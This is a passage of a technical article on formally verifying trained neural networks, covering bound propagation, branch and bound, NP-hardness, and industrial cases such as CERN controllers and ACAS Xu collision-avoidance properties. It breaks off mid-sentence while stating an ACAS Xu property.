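# Formal verification of real trained neural networks: choosing properties and practical obstacles

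## What does it mean to prove something about a trained network?

Formal verification of a neural network means proving mathematically that a trained network satisfies a precisely stated condition for every input in a given region, including inputs no one has tested. A program that tries to prove or refute such a condition is called a verifier. Engineers have long used formal verification on chip designs, cryptographic protocols and operating-system kernels. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) traces the first attempt to verify a neural network to a 2001 method for simple networks with one hidden layer, and dates the first work on non-trivial networks to about 2017. Since 2020, developers have compared their verifiers every year at VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. Most of the interest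 comes from uses in which a rare wrong output could do serious harm, such as collision avoidance for aircraft, self-driving cars and medical diagnosis.

### The network as a fixed function

Verification starts after training, when the network is a long, fixed list of numbers and a recipe for combining them with an input. Each layer takes a vector x, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases, applies an activation function and passes the result to the next layer. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) accordingly defines a network as a composition of functions, one per layer. The activation function that verification research has studied most is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

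A network's function can be exactly defined and still be hard to understand. Bollig gives two tiny networks, each with two inputs, three ReLU neurons and one output. The first has weights of 1, 0 and −1 and returns exactly the larger of its two inputs. The second has weights like 0.33 and 1.13, and it is much less clear what it computes. It returns 3.049 for the inputs (3, 2) and 9.026 for (4, 9), so it looks like a slightly inaccurate version of the first.

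Is it? To ask the question properly one needs a property, which always has the same form:

for all x in X, the output condition holds.

X is the input region, very often a box defined by lower and upper limits on each input. For Bollig's network, one might propose that for all x1 and x2 between 0 and 10, the output lies within 0.1 of the larger input. The tests at (3, 2) and (4, 9) both pass, but at (10, 0) the network outputs 10.853, so (10, 0) is a counterexample and the property is false.

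Here one more test would have disproved the property if the tester had picked that point. If the property had been true, no number of passed tests would have proved it, because the box contains infinitely many points. Bunel and colleagues quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra: "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". A proof shows that the stated condition holds at every point in the box, but it doesn't cover points outside the box or any other condition.

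A property of a real network usually says that every input in some set must produce an output that meets a given condition. The most studied property, local robustness, requires the network's top-scoring class to stay the same for all images that differ from a given image by at most a small amount in each pixel. For a network that advises aircraft, a property might require a "clear of conflict" message whenever the other aircraft is far enough away.

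Proving one of these properties does not prove the network correct. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) contrasts such proofs with Alan Turing's 1949 proof that a small routine for computing factorials always stops and gives the right answer. Turing could define the right answer, but nobody can define which arrays of pixels show a cat, and people train networks for such tasks precisely because they lack a definition. People who verify networks therefore have to choose partial properties to prove.

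In another respect, networks are easier to verify than programs. A program may loop for a number of steps that depends on its input in complicated ways, and software verification is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case. A feed-forward network runs through a fixed sequence of layers and stops. For a ReLU network and a condition made of linear inequalities, a verifier can always reach an answer given unlimited time.

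Ordinary software verifiers do poorly on neural-network code. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight leading ones on 912 pieces of such code. On average, they gave a correct verdict for 11% of the pieces and a wrong verdict for 3%. Dedicated network verifiers can handle much larger networks, partly because they treat the network as a function on real numbers and ignore memory, code libraries and rounding. However, rounding in deployed code can be large enough to invalidate a proof.

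### Four ways for a query to end

A query consists of one network, one property and one time limit. Verifiers approach it from the negative side. As Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, set out, the verifier looks for some x in X at which the output condition fails. Four things can happen:

- SAT (short for "satisfiable"): the verifier has found a counterexample, and the property is false.
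- UNSAT: no counterexample exists, and the property is true.
- Timeout: the clock ran out first.
- Unknown: the verifier finished its calculation, but the result was too imprecise to decide either way.

A result of SAT means that the property fails, though it is easy to misread as the opposite. The file given to the verifier describes the failure, so "satisfiable" means that some input satisfies that description.

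An engineer must trust the tool more when it answers UNSAT than when it answers SAT. Anyone can check a SAT answer by running the network on the counterexample, but an UNSAT answer normally comes with nothing so simple to check. VNN-COMP's rules reflect this difference. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce a valid counterexample, or its answer counts as wrong. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) also gives the scoring. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout or an "unknown" earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150.

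That heavy penalty protects soundness. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property. Neither is worth much alone, since a program that answers "unknown" to everything is sound and one that answers "proved" to everything never misses a true property. Useful tools put soundness first and are then as complete as is practical. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) points out that under a time limit a complete verifier behaves like an incomplete one and resolves only some of its queries. Because it is complete, a longer time limit can let it resolve more of them.

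### A two-input network by hand

All the main techniques show up in a network small enough for pencil and paper. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and two ReLU neurons, p and q:

p = ReLU(x1 + x2)

q = ReLU(x1 − x2)

f = p − q

The property to prove is f ≥ −0.5 for all inputs in the box.

The approach that requires the least computation pushes the limits on the inputs through the network one operation at a time. The sum x1 + x2 lies between 0 and 2, and so does p. The difference x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so q lies between 0 and 1. With these bounds, p − q is at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 2 − 0 = 2, so f lies in [−1, 2]. This interval is correct but too wide to prove the property, because part of it lies below −0.5, so a verifier that stopped here would have to return "unknown".

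The calculation is an instance of bound propagation, which computes guaranteed limits on each layer's values from the limits on the layer before. With plain intervals, the lower limit on a weighted sum is its value when every input with a positive weight is at its lower limit and every input with a negative weight is at its upper limit.

The value −1 is impossible because it would need p = 0 and q = 1 at the same time, and q = 1 only when x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, which makes p = 1 as well. Interval arithmetic misses this because it treats p and q as independent, although both depend on the same two inputs. In a deep network this error compounds from layer to layer. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced sharper bounds with interval bounds in part of a calculation on digit-recognition networks, the final lower bounds loosened by about 5.6 for a network with four layers and by 792 for one with six.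 Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, get useful results from intervals by training the network so that its interval bounds are tight. They concede that the bounds can be quite weak for general networks.

A person would instead split the problem into cases. Since x1 + x2 is never negative in this box, p is always x1 + x2, and only q has two cases.

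If x1 ≥ x2, then q = x1 − x2, and f = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2.

If x1 ≤ x2, then q = 0, and f = x1 + x2.

Neither expression can be negative, so f ≥ 0 over the whole box. This bound is stronger than the property requires, which completes the proof. The verifier returns UNSAT.

Splitting into cases helps only if the method of computing bounds can use the condition that defines each case. In the case x1 ≥ x2, the algebra did this by cancelling x1. If we had made the same split but kept plain intervals, p would still range over [0, 2] and q over [0, 1], so the lower limit would still be −1.

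### Sloping bounds in place of cases

Checking by cases is exact, but the number of cases can double with every undecided neuron. The prototype aircraft collision avoidance networks in *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) have 300 ReLU neurons each. That means up to 2^300 cases, a 91-digit number, so a practical verifier has to avoid splitting wherever it can.

Linear relaxation is the main way of doing this. When the input z of a ReLU neuron lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the graph of ReLU is flat up to zero and then rises. The verifier encloses this graph in a triangle, where the neuron's output is at least 0, at least z, and at most u·(z − l)/(u − l), the straight line joining the ends of the graph. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) used this enclosure to approximate a whole network by linear inequalities.

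For q in the example, z is x1 − x2, l is −1 and u is 1, so q ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2. Substituting this into the output gives

f ≥ (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 = 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.5.

The right-hand side is smallest at x1 = x2 = 0, where it equals −0.5. This proves the property without splitting, but with no margin. The bound improves on −1 because q's bound is kept as a formula in x1 and x2, which preserves the shared dependence on the inputs until the final step. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced *CROWN*, which does this for large networks. It gives each neuron its own pair of sloping bounds and substitutes backwards, layer by layer, until only the network's inputs remain.

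The property f ≥ −0.1 is also true, but the relaxed bound still reaches −0.5, because at the origin the triangle permits q = 0.5 where the real network has q = 0. The answer is therefore "unknown". A better enclosure cannot, in general, remove the need for cases. Even the most accurate relaxation of single neurons was already known to be incomplete for general ReLU networks. In *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) show that relaxing several neurons jointly has the same kind of limit, and that dividing up the input region is one way to overcome it.

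### Branch and bound

Modern verifiers therefore combine the two ideas. They bound first, and split only where the bound is too loose. Bunel and colleagues describe the procedure as a loop over a list of open cases, which begins with the original query as its only entry:

1. Take a case from the list and split it into smaller cases.
2. Compute a lower bound on the output for each one. If the bound already satisfies the property, drop that case.
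3. Try some concrete inputs in the remaining cases. If one violates the property, stop and answer SAT.
4. Put the undecided cases back on the list. When the list is empty, answer UNSAT.

To fit every property into this loop, they first add a final layer that turns the property into a question about one number. For the property f ≥ −0.5, the added layer outputs f + 0.5, and the verifier checks whether its minimum over the box is below zero. Conditions joined by "and" or "or" need a few more such layers.

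To prove f ≥ −0.1, the loop needs one split on the sign of x1 − x2, after which both cases follow as they did by hand. A verifier can also split the input box instead of a neuron. For example, it can prove the original property, f ≥ −0.5, with interval bounds alone by dividing the box into three. It first cuts the box at x2 = 0.5. In the upper half, p is at least 0.5 and q is at most 0.5, so f ≥ 0. It then cuts the lower half at x1 = 0.5, and the intervals give f ≥ −0.5 in each of the two quarters.

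But the same loop never ends when the property to prove is f ≥ 0, because however small the boxes become, the one in the corner at (0, 0) has some width w, and intervals give f a lower bound of −w there. Splitting on the neuron instead finishes the proof in one step. In the experiments of Bunel and colleagues, splitting the input worked very well for small problems with few inputs but poorly for image networks, where splitting on neurons did better.

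The loop's speed depends on what is split and how long each bound takes to compute. Older versions solved a linear program, an optimisation problem with only linear constraints, for every case. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and Xu, 2021) instead adds the conditions created by splits, such as x1 − x2 ≥ 0, to bound propagation as adjustable penalty terms. A graphics processor can then bound very many cases at once. The paper reports speedups of up to a thousand times over branch and bound with linear programs. α,β-CROWN, the verifier developed from this work, took first place at VNN-COMP 2026.

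### The older route through general solvers

Most methods from 2017 encoded the network as a set of constraints and gave these to a solver, either general-purpose or specially adapted.

One version is mixed-integer programming, in which some variables may take only whole values. Each undecided ReLU gets a switch δ that must be 0 or 1. For q in the example, the constraints are

q ≥ 0, q ≥ x1 − x2, q ≤ δ, q ≤ (x1 − x2) + (1 − δ).

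With δ = 0, the constraints force q to be 0, and with δ = 1, they force q to equal x1 − x2. The neuron p needs no switch because its input cannot be negative in the box. Tjeng and colleagues call such a neuron stably active. If δ can take any value between 0 and 1, adding the last two constraints gives q ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2, which is Ehlers's sloping bound again.

The other version is satisfiability modulo theories, or SMT, which combines a solver for yes-or-no logic with a solver for arithmetic. Reluplex, the verifier of Katz and colleagues, works this way. It starts from values that may break some constraints and repairs them one at a time. Suppose it is searching for a violation of f ≥ −0.5 and tries x1 = x2 = 0, p = 0, q = 0.6. The output is −0.6, which violates the property, but q does not match its input, which is 0. Raising that input to 0.6 requires x1 − x2 = 0.6. Then x1 + x2 is at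 least 0.6, so p must rise to at least 0.6 and f returns to 0 or more. When repairs to the same neuron keep failing like this, Reluplex splits that neuron into its two cases. Ehlers's tool, Planet, assigns cases to neurons from the start and uses linear programming to discard combinations that cannot occur.

Bunel and colleagues showed that Reluplex and Planet are both special cases of branch and bound, with particular rules for splitting and bounding. The older and newer generations of verifiers are therefore more alike than they seem, and α,β-CROWN still uses an older method, a mixed-integer formulation, for some smaller networks.

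### Why the problem is hard, and how much that matters

Katz and colleagues also proved that, for ReLU networks and linear conditions, deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. A problem is in the class NP if a computer can quickly check a "yes" answer, given the right hint. NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, because a method that quickly solved every instance of one of them could be used to solve every problem in NP quickly. Nobody has such a method.

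Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found gaps in the original proof and repaired them, and their version shows where the difficulty sits. The right hint is the on/off pattern of the ReLUs. Fix the pattern and the network becomes linear, so an ordinary linear program settles the rest in reasonable time. In the other direction, they turn a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is 3SAT, which asks for true/false values that satisfy a list of three-part clauses. A pair of ReLUs can compute

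max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½,

which is zero only when x is exactly 0 or 1. This forces a continuous input to act as a true/false variable, and further neurons check the clauses. An input that meets all the conditions exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

Unless P = NP, no verifier can be both complete and fast on all networks. Sälzer and Lange prove that verification stays NP-complete even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Limiting the number of ReLUs makes the problem tractable in theory, because it also limits the number of activation patterns.

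Verification is easier when a network has few inputs, but it can still be hard. Consider a network with d inputs, ℓ layers and n neurons in each hidden layer. Its input space divides into at most about n^((ℓ−1)·d) regions on which the network is linear, and one can check these regions one by one. With one hidden layer, there are at most about n² regions for two inputs, which is manageable, but the bound rises to about n^10 for ten inputs. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo et al., 2025) proves that no method can do essentially better in the worst case, under a standard assumption about how hard 3SAT is. Even with a single input, the problem remains NP-hard if the number of layers may grow.

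These are all worst-case results, and the worst cases are networks built to encode puzzles. The results do not show that a particular trained network is hard to verify, and for some properties the best verifiers have handled networks with more than a million neurons. The difficulty depends largely on how many ReLUs are undecided over the chosen region, which can be far fewer than the network contains. In the example, one of the two ReLUs was undecided.

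Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect on a digit classifier trained to be robust, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they computed the limits on each neuron from this small region of inputs, their solver explored about two cases per image on average and needed no search for at least half of the images. They then computed the limits as if the input could be any valid image, and imposed the small region only afterwards. The network and the property were the same, but the looser limits left many more neurons undecided. The average rose to about 650 cases per image, and solving time rose from 0.08 to 56 seconds.

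## Which real networks are suitable for verification?

A team can screen a network before installing any verifier. Eight questions cover most of what matters:

1. What harm can a wrong output do?
2. Would a simpler safeguard prevent that harm?
3. Do the inputs have a physical meaning?
4. How many inputs vary in the property?
5. How large is the network?
6. Does a verifier support every layer, and any processing that comes before the first one?
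7. Can the team read the weights?
8. How often does someone retrain the network?

A proof isn't worth the effort if an error would be harmless or a line of ordinary code would catch it. The other six questions are about whether a proof is feasible.

### Harm and simpler safeguards

*Towards safe and reliable Neural Networks controllers* (Fernandez Adiego, 2024) lists the possible consequences of an unexpected output in a critical system at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva: long accelerator stoppages, damage to expensive equipment, and even danger to staff. Other equipment usually protects the staff. *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, a 2025 review by Fink, Adiego and colleagues, notes that the process industry's safety standard, IEC 61511, does not cover the use of neural networks in safety instrumented systems, the separate systems that bring a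 plant to a safe state in an emergency. A network failure in such a plant is therefore more likely to cause financial loss than deaths.

Some requirements need no proof. If a fan must run between 60% and 100% of full speed, one line of code after the network can force the output into that range. This approach works for limits on a single output, but it can't correct a controller's wrong choice of operating mode, because the extra code would have to compute the right one.

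### Inputs, layers and weights

To state a property, the team must write down an input region that someone who knows the plant accepts as correct. This is easy for a temperature between 20 and 25 °C but much harder for safeNLP, a VNN-COMP benchmark of small networks that classify sentences for chatbots. According to Ladner and colleagues, a language model first turns each sentence into a vector, and the verified network receives 30 numbers. The input region is the smallest box around several rewordings of one sentence, and nobody can say which other sentences, if any, the box contains.

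A property may vary only a small fraction of a network's inputs. The image classifier VGG-16 takes 150,528 input values, but some of its queries at VNN-COMP 2026 vary a single pixel. An image-generating network in the same competition has up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs. When so few inputs vary, a verifier can split the input box into smaller boxes and check each one, so the parameter count alone is a crude guide to difficulty.

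A network's layer types can rule it out immediately. Fink and colleagues restrict their review to feed-forward networks because recurrent ones, which feed their own results back in, are significantly harder to verify. The type of output also matters. *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024) reports that α,β-CROWN was unsuitable, without modification, for a network that outputs numbers instead of classes. Support has since widened, but it varies by tool. In 2026, α,β-CROWN's developers list transformers, recurrent networks and trigonometric functions among the things it handles, while another verifier, Bright, supports only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU.

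The team also needs the weights, because bound propagation calculates with them. This rules out models that suppliers offer only over the internet, including many commercial language models. Without weights, the team can still search for counterexamples. SobolBox, a VNN-COMP entrant, samples each network as a black box, and its developer describes the resulting UNSAT answers as "high-confidence but unsound".

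Retraining changes the weights, so earlier proofs no longer apply. The full set of queries has to finish in the time between versions.

### Neural controllers at CERN

CERN staff have tried neural networks for correcting the readings of radiation monitors, steering beams, aligning crystals and running cooling towers. Of these, they have verified the cooling-tower network most thoroughly.

The cooling towers supply cold water to equipment of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), including its cryogenics. A controller chooses one of three modes (ventilation, showering with the fan off, or bypass) and sets the fan speed. The best available method is model predictive control, which forecasts the tower's behaviour with a model and solves an optimisation problem at every step. This takes more memory and computing power than a programmable logic controller, the rugged computer that runs industrial plant,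 can easily provide. *Verification of neural networks meets PLC code* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues, 2023) therefore studies a network that imitates model predictive control. The network takes three temperatures as inputs and has four hidden layers of eight neurons each.

They checked six kinds of property:

- whether each mode can occur;
- whether each range of fan speeds can occur;
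- whether the fan stays between 60% and 100% in ventilation mode;
- whether ventilation mode persists when all three temperatures rise;
- whether a calculation in the output layer can overflow;
- whether a slight change in the inputs can change the mode.

The tools found counterexamples to every property except the overflow property, but only two of the violations were real failures. One was a fan speed outside its permitted range, and the other was a change of mode as the temperatures rose. The team replayed a fan-speed counterexample in Siemens's controller simulator and got the same fault. The other counterexamples were expected. For the first two kinds of property, a "counterexample" is an input that produces the mode or speed in question, and the engineers want such inputs to exist. Slight changes to the input must also switch the mode somewhere, since the modes have borders.

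The tools differed greatly in speed and in which properties they could check. The network verifier nnenum answered each query it could handle in under a second. But it accepted only one output, so the team had to split the network in two, which ruled out every property involving both mode and fan speed. It also could not handle the final softmax layers (which turn scores into probabilities), so the team left them out. They also tried α,β-CROWN but gave up because of compatibility and reproducibility problems. PLCverif, CERN's own checker for controller programs, could express all six kinds of property and worked on the code that would actually run. But based on its average times, running the eleven queries one after another would take about 13 hours for a network with 32 hidden neurons, so a team that retrained every night could barely keep up.

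CERN's crystal classifier is different because staff use it. Bent crystals deflect stray particles from the LHC's beam into an absorber, but only at a precise angle. To find that angle, operators rotate a crystal while two detectors record beam losses. A convolutional network labels successive stretches of the two signals as showing correct alignment, a weaker effect or nothing, and the operators read its probability curve. A wrong label could leave a crystal poorly aligned or lead to an unnecessary repeat scan. The network learned from a dataset of 1,689 labelled examples and classifies 93.9% of test examples correctly.

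Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, studied whether realistic noise could change the label a network gives a time series. They did not attempt a formal proof because, before the network's first layer, the software subtracts from each stretch of data its own average and divides by its own standard deviation. Verifiers typically need specially written bounds for such operations.

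Fink and colleagues show that skipping the step and varying the normalised numbers directly gives misleading results. Every normalised signal has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so changing a single value gives a signal that no detector reading could produce. When they searched for errors in this way, the search seemed to succeed on about 90% of test examples, but it succeeded on only 23% when replayed through the real processing.

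They settled for attacks that include the normalisation. With noise at the upper end of what they considered plausible, the attacks found no misclassification for 79.4% of test examples, and for 86.2% after further training on attacked examples. These estimates are optimistic because an attack can miss counterexamples.

### The elevator fault detector

A European industrial project produced a network that poses fewer technical problems. *Anomaly Recognition with Trustworthy Neural Networks*, by Guidotti, Pandolfo and Pulina, uses data from an elevator simulation that Siemens developed. The simulation included three faults of varying severity: an ageing pulley, sliding, and damaged bearings. Engineers at another company, WEG, condensed each journey between two floors into 187 numbers. The dataset has 2,517 journeys, of which only 112 show the ageing pulley.

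The researchers trained separate networks for two tasks: identifying the fault and estimating how far the elevator deviates from normal behaviour. They built networks of three sizes for each task, all with two hidden layers of ReLUs. The smallest has 32 and 16 hidden neurons and the largest has 128 and 64, giving a range of about 7,000 to 33,000 parameters. The fault classifiers scored between 89% and 97% on test data.

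The property was local robustness. The 187 inputs each range from 0 to 1. When each input changes by at most ε from its value in a given sample, a classifier must return the same class, and a severity network's output must change by less than 2ε. The verifier pyNeVer took between 8 and 27 seconds per query on a laptop.

| Networks | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault classifiers proved robust | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
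| Severity networks proved robust | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The failures are better read as "unknown", because Guidotti and colleagues ran pyNeVer's over-approximating algorithm, which is incomplete. They instead take the failures to mean that pyNeVer found inputs that violate the property.

The successes are also narrow, since each covers only small changes around one sample. The 187 numbers all come from the same journey, so many combinations in the box may be physically impossible. The classifier also has no "healthy" class, so it always outputs one of the three faults. Only the severity networks assess how serious the problem is, and nothing was proved about those. Still, the case shows that verifiers can easily handle some networks of a size that is useful in industry.

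### What "deployed" means

Fink and colleagues describe the crystal classifier as deployed, meaning that staff rely on it, at least until the LHC's three-year stop, which was due to begin in 2026. The cooling-tower network was only a candidate for real use, and Fink and Fernández Adiego (2023) mark it "NOT DEPLOYED YET" in *Functional Safety, Formal methods and Neural Networks at BE-ICS*.

Elsewhere, an "industrial" or "real-world" network is often one that researchers built to resemble an industrial one. Ladner and colleagues collected benchmark descriptions from VNN-COMP's contributors, who openly acknowledge such simplifications. One set of networks looks up records in a database. The original design used a tree of networks with a switch between them. Verifiers handled this poorly, so the contributors trained a single larger network instead. The contributors of an object detector based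 on YOLO, a popular design for locating objects in images, replaced its main part with a much smaller network and shrank the images to 52 by 52 pixels. The contributors of a power-grid benchmark concede that their changes to its inputs do not exactly match physical laws.

Success on a stand-in shows that a verifier can handle that kind of question, but not that the original network would be verifiable. The table gives each network's status and size.

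| Task | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Organisation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling-tower control | A few hundred | 3 | CERN | Prototype |
| Crystal alignment | Two convolutional layers | Up to 1,260 | CERN | In operation, advising staff; no formal proof |
| Elevator fault detection | 7,000–33,000 | 187 | University of Sassari, with Siemens and WEG | Research on simulated data |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | Katz and colleagues | Prototype |
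| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 in all; 2–16 in robustness queries | Collins Aerospace | Industry example for future avionics |
| Steering an aircraft on a taxiway | 203,000 | 4 | Stony Brook University | Research; a second network generates the camera image |
| Power-grid planning | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | Georgia Tech and Los Alamos | Research |
| Database and video-streaming functions | 33,000–37 million | 1–308 | α,β-CROWN team and Northeastern University | Research, partly simplified |
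| Sentence filter for chatbots (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | University researchers | Research |
| Object detection (reduced YOLO) | Far fewer than the original | 8,112 | α,β-CROWN team | Simplified stand-in |
| Image classification (VGG-16) | 138 million | 1–150,528 | Stony Brook University | Public research network |

Of these, only the crystal classifier is known to be used in its own organisation's daily work, and its developers had to rely on attacks rather than formal verification. A wildfire detector is a rare example of a working network that someone has also run through a verifier.

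### A good candidate and a poor one

The cooling-tower controller meets most of the screening criteria. Its errors could disturb the cooling of expensive equipment. Its inputs are three temperatures with known ranges, CERN has the weights, and a dedicated verifier takes less than a second per query. The softmax layers complicate verification, but a team can leave softmax out when checking the choice of mode, because it never changes which score is largest.

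CERN may not need a verifier for it. A line of code could enforce the fan-speed limits. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also tested every combination of the three temperatures to one decimal place, 273,921 in all, in 288 seconds. That test is as good as a proof if the real controller rounds its inputs in the same way, but otherwise the values in between remain unchecked. Exhaustive testing also scales badly, since a fourth input with 100 possible values would extend the test to eight hours. CERN (2024) reported energy savings of up to 50% at its cooling towers from a change in the controller's logic, and a network would have to improve on that to justify the trouble.

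*Verification of Neural Networks for Safety and Security-critical Domains* (Guidotti, 2022) describes a poor candidate: an electronic rear-view mirror, a project of the Italian company Abinsula. Four cameras film the road behind a car, and a network would detect objects and alert the driver. The mirror passes the first test because the possible harm is serious, but it fails on the inputs. One colour image of 1920 by 1080 pixels contains about 6.2 million numbers, more than 700 times as many as in the reduced YOLO benchmark of 2026, and no range of pixel values corresponds to "a motorcycle is approaching". The YOLO design Guidotti considered had 109 convolutional layers, while the networks at VNN-COMP 2021 had up to 11. Verifiers have improved greatly since then, but the competition's object detector is still a scaled-down one.

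Guidotti suggests verifying only part of such a network, or shrinking it first. In earlier experiments, he and his colleagues removed whole neurons from smaller networks, and the reduced versions performed similarly and were much easier to verify. A proof about a shrunken detector would apply to the car only if the manufacturer installed that version.

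## Which safety properties are worth proving?

Verification needs a precise specification of what the network should do, but people train networks for tasks that nobody can fully define. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this a chicken-and-egg problem in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*.

*Deep Learning & Software Engineering* (2020) recommends looking for necessary conditions for correctness, which can be easy to state even when correctness itself is not. For example, people may disagree about exactly when a drone should start to turn, but they will agree that it should not carry on as normal when another aircraft is straight ahead and closing.

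### Six kinds of property

Most of the conditions that people try to prove about networks take one of six forms.

Local robustness, the property tried on the elevator fault detector, requires of a classifier F, a known input x₀ and a limit ε that

for all x that differ from x₀ by at most ε in each input, F(x) = F(x₀).

*Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) applies local robustness to software for a space application, in which two networks classify anomalies from histograms. The property places an interval around each value in a recorded histogram. *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* reports an attempt to verify local robustness for numerical outputs, using a toy car that follows a Lego road. The car's network locates the centre of the track in an image 112 pixels wide. For changes of 0.001 in the normalised pixel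 values, the verifier could guarantee only that the centre's horizontal position lay between 9 and 107. This wide range could be due to the network's sensitivity or to loose bounds from the verifier.

Monotonicity requires that raising one input never lowers the output:

for all x and x′ in X, if x′ equals x except that input i is larger, then f(x′) ≥ f(x).

A stronger fire signal should not make a fire detector less confident. In *veriFIRE*, Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026) checked this property on a working system. Similarly, the remaining life a network predicts for an aircraft part should not rise as the part wears.

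An if-then range limits the output whenever the inputs describe a certain situation:

for all x in X, a ≤ f(x) ≤ b.

A cruise control should not accelerate when the car in front is too close. For a classifier, the condition is that it predicts a given class for every input in X, or for none of them.

Physical constraints tie the output to a law of nature. Evaporation cannot cool water below the wet-bulb temperature of the surrounding air, for instance. If a network predicted the temperature of the water leaving a cooling tower and had the wet-bulb temperature w among its inputs, it should satisfy

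for all x in X, f(x) ≥ w.

Tolerance of plausible changes replaces arbitrary noise with a transformation T that could really happen, controlled by a few parameters p:

for all p in P, F(T(x₀, p)) = F(x₀).

Here p might be the angle through which a camera has tilted. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) point out in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* that the allowed angles form an interval, even though the rotated versions of an image do not form a box in the space of pixel values. Refaeli and colleagues use the same idea for blur that varies from one sensor to the next.

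Finally, some properties relate two runs of a network. One example is a limit on how fast the output can change anywhere:

for all x and x′ in X that differ by at most δ in each input, |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε.

Some kinds of fairness have this form too. *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, by Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, describes individual fairness, which requires similar outputs for similar people. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) classes such conditions as hyperproperties, which concern several runs of the network at once. Monotonicity is also a hyperproperty, unless the engineer fixes one of the two inputs in advance. Katz and colleagues prove two-run properties by placing two copies of the network side by side and treating them as one network. This doubles the number of ReLUs, and in 2017 they succeeded only with small networks.

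### Around one point or everywhere

A local property covers inputs near one data point, and a global property covers every input the network accepts. Global properties are more useful but much harder to prove, and some are impossible to satisfy. *Deep Learning & Software Engineering* notes that it makes no sense to require a classifier to keep its label under small changes across the whole input space. The label has to switch somewhere, as the cooling-tower controller's mode does, so a global robustness property has to limit how much the scores can change rather than require the label to stay the same.

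Designers rarely care about one data point for its own sake. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that they ideally want to know about robustness in all the relevant neighbourhoods. The usual compromise is to attempt a local proof at each of many test points and report the percentage that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust.

Mangal and colleagues show what this percentage implies about new images. If it is 80% for 1,000 randomly chosen test images, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, gives 95% confidence that the share among all such images is at least about 76%. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most ε cannot push the network's accuracy on new images below that share, provided that the new images come from the same source as the test images and that changes of up to ε never alter an image's true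 class. The guarantee covers average accuracy, not any particular new image.

A third option is to define the region by a physical situation rather than around a data point. This is possible when the inputs are quantities people already reason about. The best-known case is an aircraft collision avoidance system.

### ACAS Xu: a specification from geometry

ACAS Xu is the unmanned-aircraft version of ACAS X, a family of collision avoidance systems. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) explains the reason for using a neural network in it. The original design works out the best manoeuvres in advance and stores them in a table. Even after its designers thinned it by a factor of 180, the table holds five scores for each of 120 million encounter states and takes up more than 2 GB. Older certified avionics hardware can comfortably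 hold less than 120 MB. A network trained to reproduce the table needs only a few megabytes.

Seven quantities describe an encounter. Two of them determine which network to use: the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which the designers reduced to nine values between 0 and 100 seconds. That makes 45 networks. Each takes the other five quantities as inputs:

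- ρ, the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), in feet;
- θ, the direction of the intruder relative to the drone's heading, in radians;
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the drone's, in radians;
- v_own, the drone's speed, in feet per second;
- v_int, the intruder's speed, in feet per second.

The outputs are scores for five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5° per second and a strong turn is 3° per second. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

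Because every input has a unit and a meaning, a sentence about aircraft translates directly into a box of numbers. Property 3 of Katz and colleagues states that if the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the drone, the network must not choose "clear of conflict". In numbers, for all inputs with

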